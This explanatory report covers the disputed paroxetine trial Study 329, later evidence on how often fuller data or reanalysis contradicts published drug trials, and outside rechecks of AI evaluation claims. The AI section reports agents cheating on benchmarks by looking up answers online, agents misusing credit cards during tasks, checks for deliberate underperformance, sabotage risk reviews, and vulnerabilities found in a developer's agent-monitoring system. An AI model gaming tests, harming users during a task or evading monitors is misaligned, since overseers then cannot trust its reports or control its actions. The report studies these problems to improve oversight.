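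GSK now describes the trial more candidly than the 2001 paper did. In a summary that Healy found on its French website in July 2026, the company still calls paroxetine beneficial for adolescents, but it adds that the support comes "mainly from the secondary measures" and that the primary results were not statistically significant.

### Requests to retract the paper

In 2003, Jon Jureidini and Anne Tonkin wrote a letter to the journal complaining of "distorted and unbalanced reporting", using the paper's own table of results as evidence. 1boringoldman's *the lesson of Study 329* quotes the letter.

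Murgatroyd's *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026) lists formal requests for retraction in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. The journal's editor, Andrés Martin, concluded in July 2010 that no action was necessary. He told a meeting of members of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, which owns the journal, that he had consulted the paper's authors, clinical experts, lawyers and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct. The minutes recorded no specific findings, and Martin did not answer the *BMJ*'s questions about them, according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015).

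Brown University, where Keller worked, declined in 2011 to support a retraction. After the settlement, campaigners asked it to reconsider. A university vice president told The Brown Daily Herald (2013) that Brown had reviewed Keller's part in the trial "more than a decade ago". That review could not have covered the evidence that came out later.

The journal first marked the paper in 2025, after George Murgatroyd, a retired lawyer, sued the academy and the journal's publisher, Elsevier. He had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking paroxetine and worked with Baum Hedlund, the law firm that paid Jureidini to analyse GSK documents.

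| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2025 | Murgatroyd sues in Washington, DC, under a consumer protection law |
| 8 September 2025 | He files an amended complaint |
| 30 September 2025 | The journal publishes an expression of concern |
| 19 March 2026 | Murgatroyd complains to the US National Library of Medicine |
| 24 March 2026 | The court dismisses the lawsuit |

A journal issues an expression of concern to warn readers about a paper it is investigating. In this one, the journal alerts readers to "concerns that have been raised about the article" and says a review is under way, but does not say what the concerns are. Murgatroyd believes his lawsuit forced the journal to act. The timing supports his view, though the academy would not discuss its reasons.

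The judge dismissed Murgatroyd's case without deciding whether the paper was misleading. The law let him sue only if he had bought a consumer product to test it, and the Superior Court of the District of Columbia found in its *Order* that he had bought the article for a book he was writing. The court also found that an article about paroxetine is not a consumer product, although paroxetine itself is. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Murgatroyd can file again.

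In his complaint, he asked the National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether the journal belongs in MEDLINE, its index of medical research, and to display the expression of concern prominently in PubMed, its search service. He sent similar complaints to two commercial indexes, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*. Healy reports that the indexers then asked the academy to correct the notice's placement. Healy also reports that a court rejected the academy's claim against Murgatroyd for more than $100,000 in legal fees, and that Murgatroyd was preparing a second lawsuit. The journal had not retracted the paper when Healy wrote on 13 July 2026.

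### Why hasn't the journal retracted it?

The journal has never published its reasoning. One possible defence is that nobody has shown the trial's data to be false. COPE's guidelines call for retraction when fabrication or major error has made the findings unreliable. The reanalysts' efficacy calculations matched the company's, and an editor could regard the choice of outcomes and the coding of harms as matters of interpretation for readers to debate in letters.

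That defence does not cover the paper's statement that paroxetine beat placebo on response, which its own table contradicts. The statement is wrong on any interpretation, and the journal could have corrected it in 2003 without deciding whether anyone had acted dishonestly.

Healy says that journals usually retract a paper after a university finds one of its own academics guilty of misconduct and asks them to. With 22 authors at many institutions and a company behind the trial, no single institution has to take responsibility. He and Murgatroyd also point to the money the academy and Elsevier make from selling the paper, at $41.50 and $33.39 a copy. Sales of one old article seem a weak motive, and fear of lawsuits from the authors is more plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

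Researchers still cite the 2001 paper. Web of Science listed 334 citations when the reanalysis appeared and 451 by the time of the expression of concern. Some of the 117 citations added over those ten years must be from critics, but Jureidini says that others are favourable.

### What the dispute does to pooled estimates

Doctors and guideline writers rely more on meta-analyses than on single trials, so a disputed paper can matter when meta-analyses use its numbers. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to control this in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, a network meta-analysis, which compares drugs indirectly when each has been tested against placebo. They traced each number in their main analysis to a page in the original source.

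Gong and colleagues screened 4,249 records and included four trials. Study 329 was not among them because the main analysis required each group's average score and standard deviation at the end of treatment, and the paroxetine result was available only as an adjusted comparison. They reported that comparison separately and rated the trial at high risk of bias, citing the reanalysis.

The estimates below are standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between drug and placebo by the standard deviation so that analysts can combine results from different depression scales. Negative values favour the drug. The older figures come from a 2016 analysis of children and adolescents by Andrea Cipriani and colleagues, as reported in *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents*.

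| Drug | Gong and colleagues, 2026 | Cipriani and colleagues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Desipramine | −1.80 (−2.57 to −1.03) | −0.45 (−1.52 to 0.62) |
| Amitriptyline | −0.17 (−0.88 to 0.55) | 0.08 (−1.45 to 1.61) |
| Fluoxetine | −0.15 (−0.39 to 0.08) | −0.51 (−0.99 to −0.03) |
| Paroxetine | Not in the main analysis | −0.16 (−0.86 to 0.54) |

Only desipramine, an older antidepressant, beat placebo in the 2026 analysis, and that result comes from a single 1998 trial with 36 patients in the comparison. When Gong and colleagues removed this trial, no drug was significantly better than placebo, and this was still true when they also removed a small 1996 trial of amitriptyline.

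The desipramine result also shows that finding a number in its source does not make it right. The two groups differed by 3.8 points on the HAM-D, and Gong and colleagues confirmed that the trial's report gives a standard deviation of 2.1. That figure may be a standard error, a much smaller quantity that authors sometimes confuse with the standard deviation. In Study 329 the standard deviation was about 8, which would turn the same 3.8 points into an effect of about −0.5, close to Cipriani's estimate.

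Fluoxetine's estimate is weaker than it was in 2016, but the new figure comes from one trial and does not rule out a modest benefit. Plöderl's *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials* argues that the drug's apparent effect has shrunk because of biases in the early trials. The 2026 analysis is too small to test this. Gong and colleagues also chose their main eligibility rules after the fact and call their results exploratory.

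Including Study 329 would have made little difference to the estimated benefit. The company's calculations and the reanalysts' both give a standardised difference on the HAM-D of about −0.2 for paroxetine, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.1. The choice of outcome matters more. The odds ratio in favour of paroxetine is 1.6 for response, the planned outcome, and 2.0 for a score of 8 or less, one of the outcomes the authors added.

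The estimate of harm depends heavily on the source. The 2001 paper reports an excess of suicidal or self-injurious behaviour of 4.2 percentage points on paroxetine, and the reanalysis reports 9.5. Gong and colleagues did not pool harms, partly because the restored trials had shown that influential papers omitted or misrepresented harms.

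## How often does fuller data overturn a published trial result?

Rosiglitazone, Tamiflu and Study 329 became famous because outsiders contradicted the published accounts, and in each case somebody already had a reason to be suspicious. So these cases can't show how often fuller data contradicts a published result. To estimate a rate, researchers need to choose a set of trials before they know what the fuller record contains, then report the agreements as well as the contradictions. Several groups have tried this, and their estimates range from zero to about a third, mostly because they counted different things.

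### Papers against the FDA's verdict

A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The FDA's reviewers then judge each trial on the outcome named in its protocol. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used those reviews to check whether and how journals had reported 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues did the same for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). They treated the first comparison with placebo in each paper as its main result, because that is what a busy doctor would see.

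| | Older antidepressants | Newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's reviews | 74 | 30 |
| Unpublished | 23 | 6 |
| Published, in conflict with the FDA's verdict | 11 | 2 |
| Published, in agreement with it | 40 | 22 |
| Negative trials that a journal reported as negative | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

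The count of 23 unpublished trials comes from *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the 2008 data. The effects are standardised mean differences, and this time positive values favour the drug.

For efficacy in this one class of drugs, the table shows that the FDA's files contradicted 11 of the 51 published older trials (22%) and two of the 24 published newer ones (8%). Unpublished trials distorted the older literature more than these contradictions did. The FDA judged about half of the older trials positive, but about nine in ten of the published ones looked positive.

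Both contradictions among the newer drugs involve desvenlafaxine. Its maker published two negative trials together in one paper with a positive result. Pooling alone would not have produced that result. When Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's figures for the two trials, the effect was 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28. The paper reached significance by changing the planned statistical method for handling dropouts. Many statisticians prefer the substitute to carrying forward a patient's last score. But the paper put the pooled result in its abstract and didn't report the two nonsignificant results until the fifth page of the results section.

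Selective reporting exaggerated the benefit of the older antidepressants by about a third. Correcting for it reduced the published benefit by anywhere from 10% for fluoxetine to 41% for nefazodone. For the newer drugs the inflation was about a fifth, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Counting only those doses understates the inflation, because the FDA approves doses that succeed in trials, and companies publish the successful trials.

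Reporting probably improved. Journals began to require trial registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required it for many trials. But five of the six unpublished newer trials were of a single drug, vilazodone, and the two newest drugs had no discrepancies. With so few companies in the sample, one company's habits can change the percentages a lot.

The register that GSK set up after the New York lawsuit allows a similar check on paroxetine, one that also covers trials done after the drug's approval. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014), in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, found 12 suitable anxiety trials in the register, eight of them published. The average effect was 0.32 in the published trials and 0.17 in the four unpublished ones. It was 0.27 across all 12, so the published trials overstated the benefit by 0.05, as they did for the newer antidepressants.

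### What papers leave out

Turner and colleagues looked only at whether the drugs worked. The gaps are larger for harms, but it is harder to tell how they affect a trial's conclusions.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses drugs for the public insurance system, asks companies for their full clinical study reports. In *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2013), Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues examined 101 trials for which IQWiG had received a full report. They listed 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects, and checked where a reader could find usable numbers for each.

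| Type of outcome | Complete in the study report | Complete in a journal or register |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,080 outcomes | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Adverse events of special concern for the condition | 84% | 27% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |

An outcome counted as "complete" only if it was reported in enough detail for a meta-analysis, so an average without its standard error did not qualify. Companies therefore did not necessarily misreport the other 61% of outcomes. Still, 34% of the outcomes were missing altogether from the public accounts of their trials, and another 13% belonged to trials with no public account.

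Wieseler and colleagues did not count how often the extra information changed a trial's conclusion. Their one clear example was reboxetine, an antidepressant. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, its maker handed over the relevant study reports only after an intense public debate. The new data partly reversed what reviewers had concluded from the published papers. But reboxetine is another famous case, and the 101 trials were not a random sample. Companies had not supplied full reports for another 167 trials in the same assessments.

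Le Noury's team cited a study of 142 psychiatric drug trials by Hughes and colleagues. According to *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 defence of the FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants, the study found that journal articles left out 62% of all deaths in companies' online registers, 53% of the suicides, and 46% of the other suicidal events and injuries. Those omissions are indefensible in a safety record, but the percentages don't show whether deaths were more common on the drugs than on placebo.

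Omissions on this scale can leave the comparison between groups roughly unchanged. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone for treatment of patients* counted 650 serious adverse events in the study reports for 35 trials of these two related antipsychotics, and 82 in the journal papers. The relative risks from the two sources did not differ significantly. This is only mildly reassuring, because chance alone can easily make a ratio based on 82 events wrong by a factor of 1.5.

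Papers can also omit more adverse events from one treatment group than from another. In eight trials of psychotherapy assisted by MDMA (ecstasy), *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found 13 serious adverse events in the public register and nine in the papers. All four missing events were in the MDMA groups. One was suicidal behaviour, but another was a broken collarbone, and four events are too few to establish a pattern.

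Counts of discrepancies also need careful reading. A 2026 study of COVID-19 drug trials, *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, found that the register and the paper differed on serious adverse events in 72% of publications and on deaths in 59%. But 21 trials reported zero deaths in the register and only 12 did so in print, so several papers may have left out that nobody died.

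A longer document can make a trial look better or worse. In *BMJ Open* in 2014, Jefferson and colleagues rated the same Tamiflu trials for bias using journal papers, core reports without most of the appendices, and full study reports. The ratings tended to worsen as the documents became fuller. The reverse happened with the painkiller diclofenac, whose study reports averaged 181 pages, compared with 13 for the papers. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* found that the papers had omitted evidence of sound randomisation and blinding, so reviewers who had only the papers would have marked down good trials.

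### Running the analysis again

Another approach is to obtain the participants' data and repeat the analysis. The most often quoted figure comes from *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), in which Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues searched the medical literature for reanalyses that addressed the same question as the original trial. Of the 37 they found, 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion about which patients, or how many, should receive the treatment.

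The one-third figure may overstate how many trials would fail a recheck. John Ioannidis, the senior author, said the high proportion might be partly an artifact, because a reanalysis that confirms the original is very hard to publish (Conger, 2014, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*). As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 teams reanalyse trials and 50 of them reach a new conclusion. If journals publish half of those 50 but only 5% of the 950 confirmations, readers see 25 contradictions and about 48 confirmations, which makes a true rate of 5% look like 34%.

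Two later projects avoided the filter by choosing the trials first. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, started with 37 trials from the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both required authors to share their data. They obtained usable data for 17. The reanalysis fully matched the main results of 14 trials, and it produced slightly different numbers but the same conclusion for two more. The paper for the remaining trial did not describe its method well enough to repeat.

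One of the two imperfect matches involved a real error. In a trial of brief therapy after a suicide attempt, the original analysts had treated repeated attempts by one person as attempts by different people. Correcting this left the hazard ratio at 0.17 and barely widened the interval, from 0.07–0.46 to 0.06–0.49.

Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, sought to reanalyse trials behind drug approvals by the EMA, which, unlike the FDA, does not reanalyse companies' data itself. They identified 292 main studies of medicines approved between 2017 and 2019, chose 62 at random and asked the sponsors for the data. They received data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days, and their reanalyses confirmed the results of all ten.

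According to the summary, 16% of the trials were reproduced. This figure is easy to misread because it counts the 52 trials without data as failures, and so measures access to data. The most common reason for refusing to share data was that part of the study was still running, but 40 of the 52 trials belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

Whether a result counted as reproduced was also a matter of judgement. In five of the ten trials, the two researchers who compared the results accepted the match only after the reanalyst had seen the company's statistical plan and corrected for differences. For at least four outcomes, the new estimate still differed from the company's by more than 0.10 standard deviations, which is as large as the inflation that Turner's team found in the older antidepressant literature. These differences didn't matter much here because most of the effects were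 large, but they would matter for a drug with an effect of 0.3.

Together, the two projects checked 26 trials and found no contradicted conclusions. If those trials were a random sample of all trials, that result would be unlikely with a true contradiction rate above about 11%. But the researchers had asked for data on 99 trials and received usable data on 27, and nobody knows whether the conclusions of the other 72 would have held up. Naudet and colleagues acknowledge that investigators who are confident in their results may be more willing to share their data.

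Data sharing has not become routine since. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, compared 65 surgical trials published before a new journal data-sharing policy with 65 published after it, and found no association between the policy and sharing. Siebert's group has registered a follow-up with Vivli, a data-sharing platform, using trials already listed on three such platforms. By 2022, the group had agreement to release data for 90% of the 62 trials it had selected. The follow-up should produce many more completed reanalyses, though only of trials that sponsors were willing to list.

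### Why the answers differ

| Study | How trials entered the sample | What the researchers compared | Contradicted conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, older drugs | All eligible trials in FDA reviews | The paper's leading result and the FDA's verdict | 11 of 51 published |
| Turner and colleagues, newer drugs | The same | The same | 2 of 24 published |
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Somebody published a reanalysis | Advice on whom to treat | 13 of 37 |
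| Naudet and colleagues | Two journals, if the authors shared data | Primary outcomes, by the published method | 0 of 16 |
| Siebert and colleagues | Random draw, if the sponsor shared data | Primary outcomes, by the protocol | 0 of 10 |

Selection explains part of the spread. Published reanalyses have gone through the selection that Ioannidis described, which pushes the rate up, while shared data come from people who agreed to a check, which pushes it down. The true rate for an ordinary trial is probably between 0% and 35%, most likely nearer 0%. Siebert's sample also favoured successful trials, since regulators had approved all the drugs and nine of the ten trials were positive.

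What a reanalysis checks matters at least as much. Naudet's team accepted the paper's method and tested whether the data produced the paper's numbers. Study 329 would have passed that test on its two primary outcomes, because GSK's calculations were correct. Siebert's reanalyst worked from the protocol and would have found no significant benefit on either outcome, contradicting the paper's claim that paroxetine worked. Neither project would have found the suicidal events, because both used cleaned datasets and looked only at primary outcomes.

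A prominent paper reported less major bleeding with the painkiller celecoxib than with rival drugs, based on results at six months. According to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, the protocol specified one year, and regulators' analyses at that point did not confirm the benefit. The paper's six-month numbers were right, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed that its message was wrong.

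One of Siebert's ten successes, a trial of esketamine for depression, has a similar flaw. The protocol allowed the company to test the lower dose only if the higher dose beat placebo first, and it did not. The paper acknowledged that the lower dose "could not be formally tested", but still reported a P value of 0.027 for it and presented the trial as supporting the drug. Siebert and colleagues recorded this as spin but still classed the trial as reproduced, which is consistent with their narrow definition.

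Because of unpublished trials, a literature in which every paper passed Naudet's test could still exaggerate a drug's benefit considerably.

There is no rate for harms, because none of these projects compared published harms with the original case report forms in a random sample of trials. This is partly because the work takes so long. Le Noury's team spent a thousand hours on a third of the forms from one small trial.

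### Reanalysts with a stake in the answer

Science Codex's *Reanalyses of data from randomized clinical trials can lead to different conclusions* notes that opponents of open data warn of "rogue" reanalysis by people who lack the expertise or have conflicts of interest. The danger is real, because a reanalyst who can choose between two outcome definitions, two patient populations, two ways of handling dropouts and two statistical models has 16 possible analyses and can publish the one that gives the result they want.

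At least one original author took part in 32 of the 37 reanalyses Ebrahim examined, although people usually picture reanalysts as opponents of the drug company. Of the 13 that changed the trial's conclusion, nine favoured treating more patients and one favoured treating fewer. Some of those changes were surely improvements, but investigators who have spent years on a treatment can have as strong a stake in the answer as its critics.

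Conger describes a trial of an injection treatment for bleeding veins in the gullet. The original analysis found fewer deaths but no reduction in repeat bleeding, while a reanalysis with a different statistical model found less repeat bleeding but no reduction in deaths. Both teams may have been honest, but a doctor would choose different patients for the treatment depending on which analysis they read.

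The recent work on fluoxetine in adolescents comes from critics. Jon Jureidini, who helped reanalyse Study 329, and his colleagues have restored the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), which randomly assigned 439 adolescents to fluoxetine, cognitive behavioural therapy, both, or placebo for 12 weeks. The original authors reported the best results for the combination, and their first paper has more than 1,900 citations, according to the University of Adelaide's *Adolescent drug trial reanalysed* (2025).

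According to Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, the reanalysts of TADS found more harm in the groups taking fluoxetine than the original team had reported, including 11 suicide-related adverse events missing from the earlier accounts. Leaving out that many is a serious reporting fault in a trial this size, but how much they change the estimated risk depends on how many occurred in each group and who classified them. TADS can't add much to an estimate of how often trials fail, because the reanalysts chose it for restoration.

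The case for fluoxetine in pediatric depression had already weakened without anyone reanalyzing patient data. *The loss of efficacy of fluoxetine in pediatric depression* (Plöderl, Lyus and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 2021 Cochrane analysis that combined the available trials and no longer found a clinically meaningful benefit. A finding can weaken because of how reviewers pool the evidence, even if every paper reported its own data correctly.

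Siebert's project has the best protection against motivated reanalysis. Before the work began, a journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the results, whatever they were. One researcher collected each trial's protocol and data. A second analysed them without seeing the study report or the paper, and was told not to look for either. Two people not involved in the analysis then compared the results, and a senior statistician was ready to repeat the work if they disagreed. For open-label trials, the reanalyst had to use the first version of the protocol, because investigators who can see how patients are doing might change the outcome measure to suit what they see.

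Even this was not fully blind, because the reanalyst knew that regulators had approved every drug and could expect positive results. A registered plan gives less protection with a famous trial, because it would be hard to find a qualified analyst who did not already know the result. For Study 329, the main safeguards were the company's own protocol and the published coding. Another option is to give several teams the same data. *Supporting Reanalysis and Reuse of Clinical Trial Data* describes a recent exercise that did this with a rectal cancer trial. If competent teams disagree, readers can see how much of the result depends on the analyst.

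Letting companies vet requests is a poor substitute for these safeguards. Pfizer rejected one of Siebert's requests, citing insufficient scientific merit, although independent reviewers had already approved the plan. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of trial investigators said they would share data for a meta-analysis, but only 73% would do so for a reanalysis of their own trial.

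## What have outsiders found when they rechecked AI evaluation claims?

Companies that develop AI models also test their own products and publish the results. An evaluation is a test that scores what a model does on a set of tasks, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Developers usually report the scores in a launch announcement and in a longer document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, covers the model's false statements, its resistance to users who try to trick it into breaking its rules, and outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research (a safety organisation). Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use such evidence to argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

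OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains a typical safety claim. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed the limits it had been given. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

Each of those percentages summarises many runs. Every run produces a transcript, the full log of what the AI system was given, wrote and did. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then scores the run. A reader of the percentage has to trust the grader and also needs to know the number of runs. If OpenAI saw no violations in 50 runs, the true rate could still be about 6%. After 1,000 runs without a violation, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.3%.

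Outsiders have checked claims like this with very different amounts of access, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest:

| What the outsiders can use | Type of check | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Replication | Whether the announced score holds for the product people can buy |
| Records of a public leaderboard | Reanalysis | Scores that a developer chose not to publish |
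| Transcripts | Reanalysis, often of the outsiders' own new runs | Cheating, broken tasks and grading errors |
| A confidential risk report | Review of the argument, with little reanalysis | Differences between the private and public accounts |
| Internal data and staff | Reanalysis | Whether unreleased models change the conclusion |

### Running the test again

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. No other model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Epoch used 290 problems, and an earlier version of the benchmark had 180. With samples that size, a 15-point gap is about four times what chance would typically produce.

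Epoch's replication did not show that OpenAI had invented its figure. The company had let o3 use far more computing time in December, and its chart also included a lower score that roughly matched Epoch's. OpenAI had since tuned the model for speed and everyday use, so the announced score may have been accurate for the model it tested but was a poor guide to the one customers got. Epoch was not fully independent, since OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. The o3 scores are now out of date, as OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

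*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, is more like a search for unpublished trials. It examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Singh and colleagues analysed records of about two million of these votes and found that some developers could enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

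Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true level on average. New votes after the launch will gradually remove this advantage, but only if the version on the leaderboard is the one the developer released.

Meta's Llama 4 entry reached second place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version that people could download came 32nd when the leaderboard's operators added it. The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests and changed their rules. Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but that is not a reason to dismiss the 27 entries.

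### Reading the transcripts

A score can be reproducible and still not measure what its label suggests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a replication of tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000. With an AI model's help, they searched the transcripts and found problems that a table of success rates would not reveal. In some runs, the agent had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. In others, agents had misused credit cards while booking flights.

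Kapoor and Stroebl published all the transcripts, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so anyone can check their interpretation. They also found that telling models to reason at greater length lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. Readers could easily miss this if a developer reported only its best score.

Some rechecks have found faults in the grader. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Some customers ask an airline for something its rules forbid, so the agent should leave the booking unchanged. The grader checks the final state of the booking database, so an agent that does nothing passes those tasks. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline part of the benchmark. If a working agent scores 50%,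 that score alone does not show how many of its successes required any skill.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. It had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. It also suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions further increased METR's confidence in the results, although METR was relying on the company's word for those answers.

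### When the answer key is wrong

Outsiders have also found that models did better than their published scores. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on six physics benchmarks and asked physicists, mostly at Yale, to examine answers the graders had rejected. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the grader or the question in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four.

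One problem was to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. But the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave the model no credit.

The physicists corrected the grading, repaired some questions and dropped others. They then ran the models on the corrected benchmarks, so the project combined reanalysis with replication. The last two columns below give the average number of questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got right per attempt, calculated from the published scores.

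| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Right answers, original | Right answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% of 100 | 90.2% of 87 | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% of 100 | 94.6% of 74 | 13.0 | 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% of 100 | 92.1% of 82 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% of 202 | 78.7% of 116 | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% of 50 | 87.2% of 49 | 30.5 | 42.8 |
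| CritPt | 32.3% of 70 | 87.5% of 54 | 22.6 | 47.3 |

Dozens of answers that had been rejected on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics were accepted under better grading. The HLE-Physics score rose by 31 points because 86 questions were removed, even though the number of right answers fell slightly. That increase is convincing only if there were good reasons to remove the questions.

CritPt's official solutions are not public, so the physicists worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they examined, even before they repaired any. The original score of 32.3% therefore seems to reflect how the answers were graded more than flaws in the questions.

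For four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. This let them find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but they would have missed any wrong answers the grader had accepted. A wrong formula seldom matches the answer key by luck, so the corrections probably move the scores in the right direction. Checking only rejected answers would be riskier on a test like τ-bench, where doing nothing can count as a success.

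A group of theoretical physicists that included Suvrat Raju found errors in the answer key to their own benchmark, *TheoPhysEval* (2026). It has 50 unpublished research problems, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The physicists at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in their own solutions. The model's final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Five such errors would lower a score of 98% to 88%.

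A score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high, because a developer may use it to argue that a model is safe, being too weak to do serious harm. An outsider who rechecks only impressive results would miss this error.

### Reviewing confidential risk reports

Much of the evidence in a risk report is unpublished, so someone who reads only the public version can judge whether the argument is coherent but not whether the evidence supports it. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it model access and free tokens.

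*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public would not. It cautioned that its methods at the time would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

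METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of AI, and METR considered the results almost uninformative about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

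METR later updated this review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but the public could not check it.

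Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes. METR's criticism may have contributed to the update, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Anthropic also corrected a different claim that month. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed an 11-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its own February verdict.

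METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The veto is still a concern, because if companies blocked unfavourable reviews, the published ones would be as unrepresentative as a drug literature that omits negative trials.

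METR has done similar work at other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considered none of the additional redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

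### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

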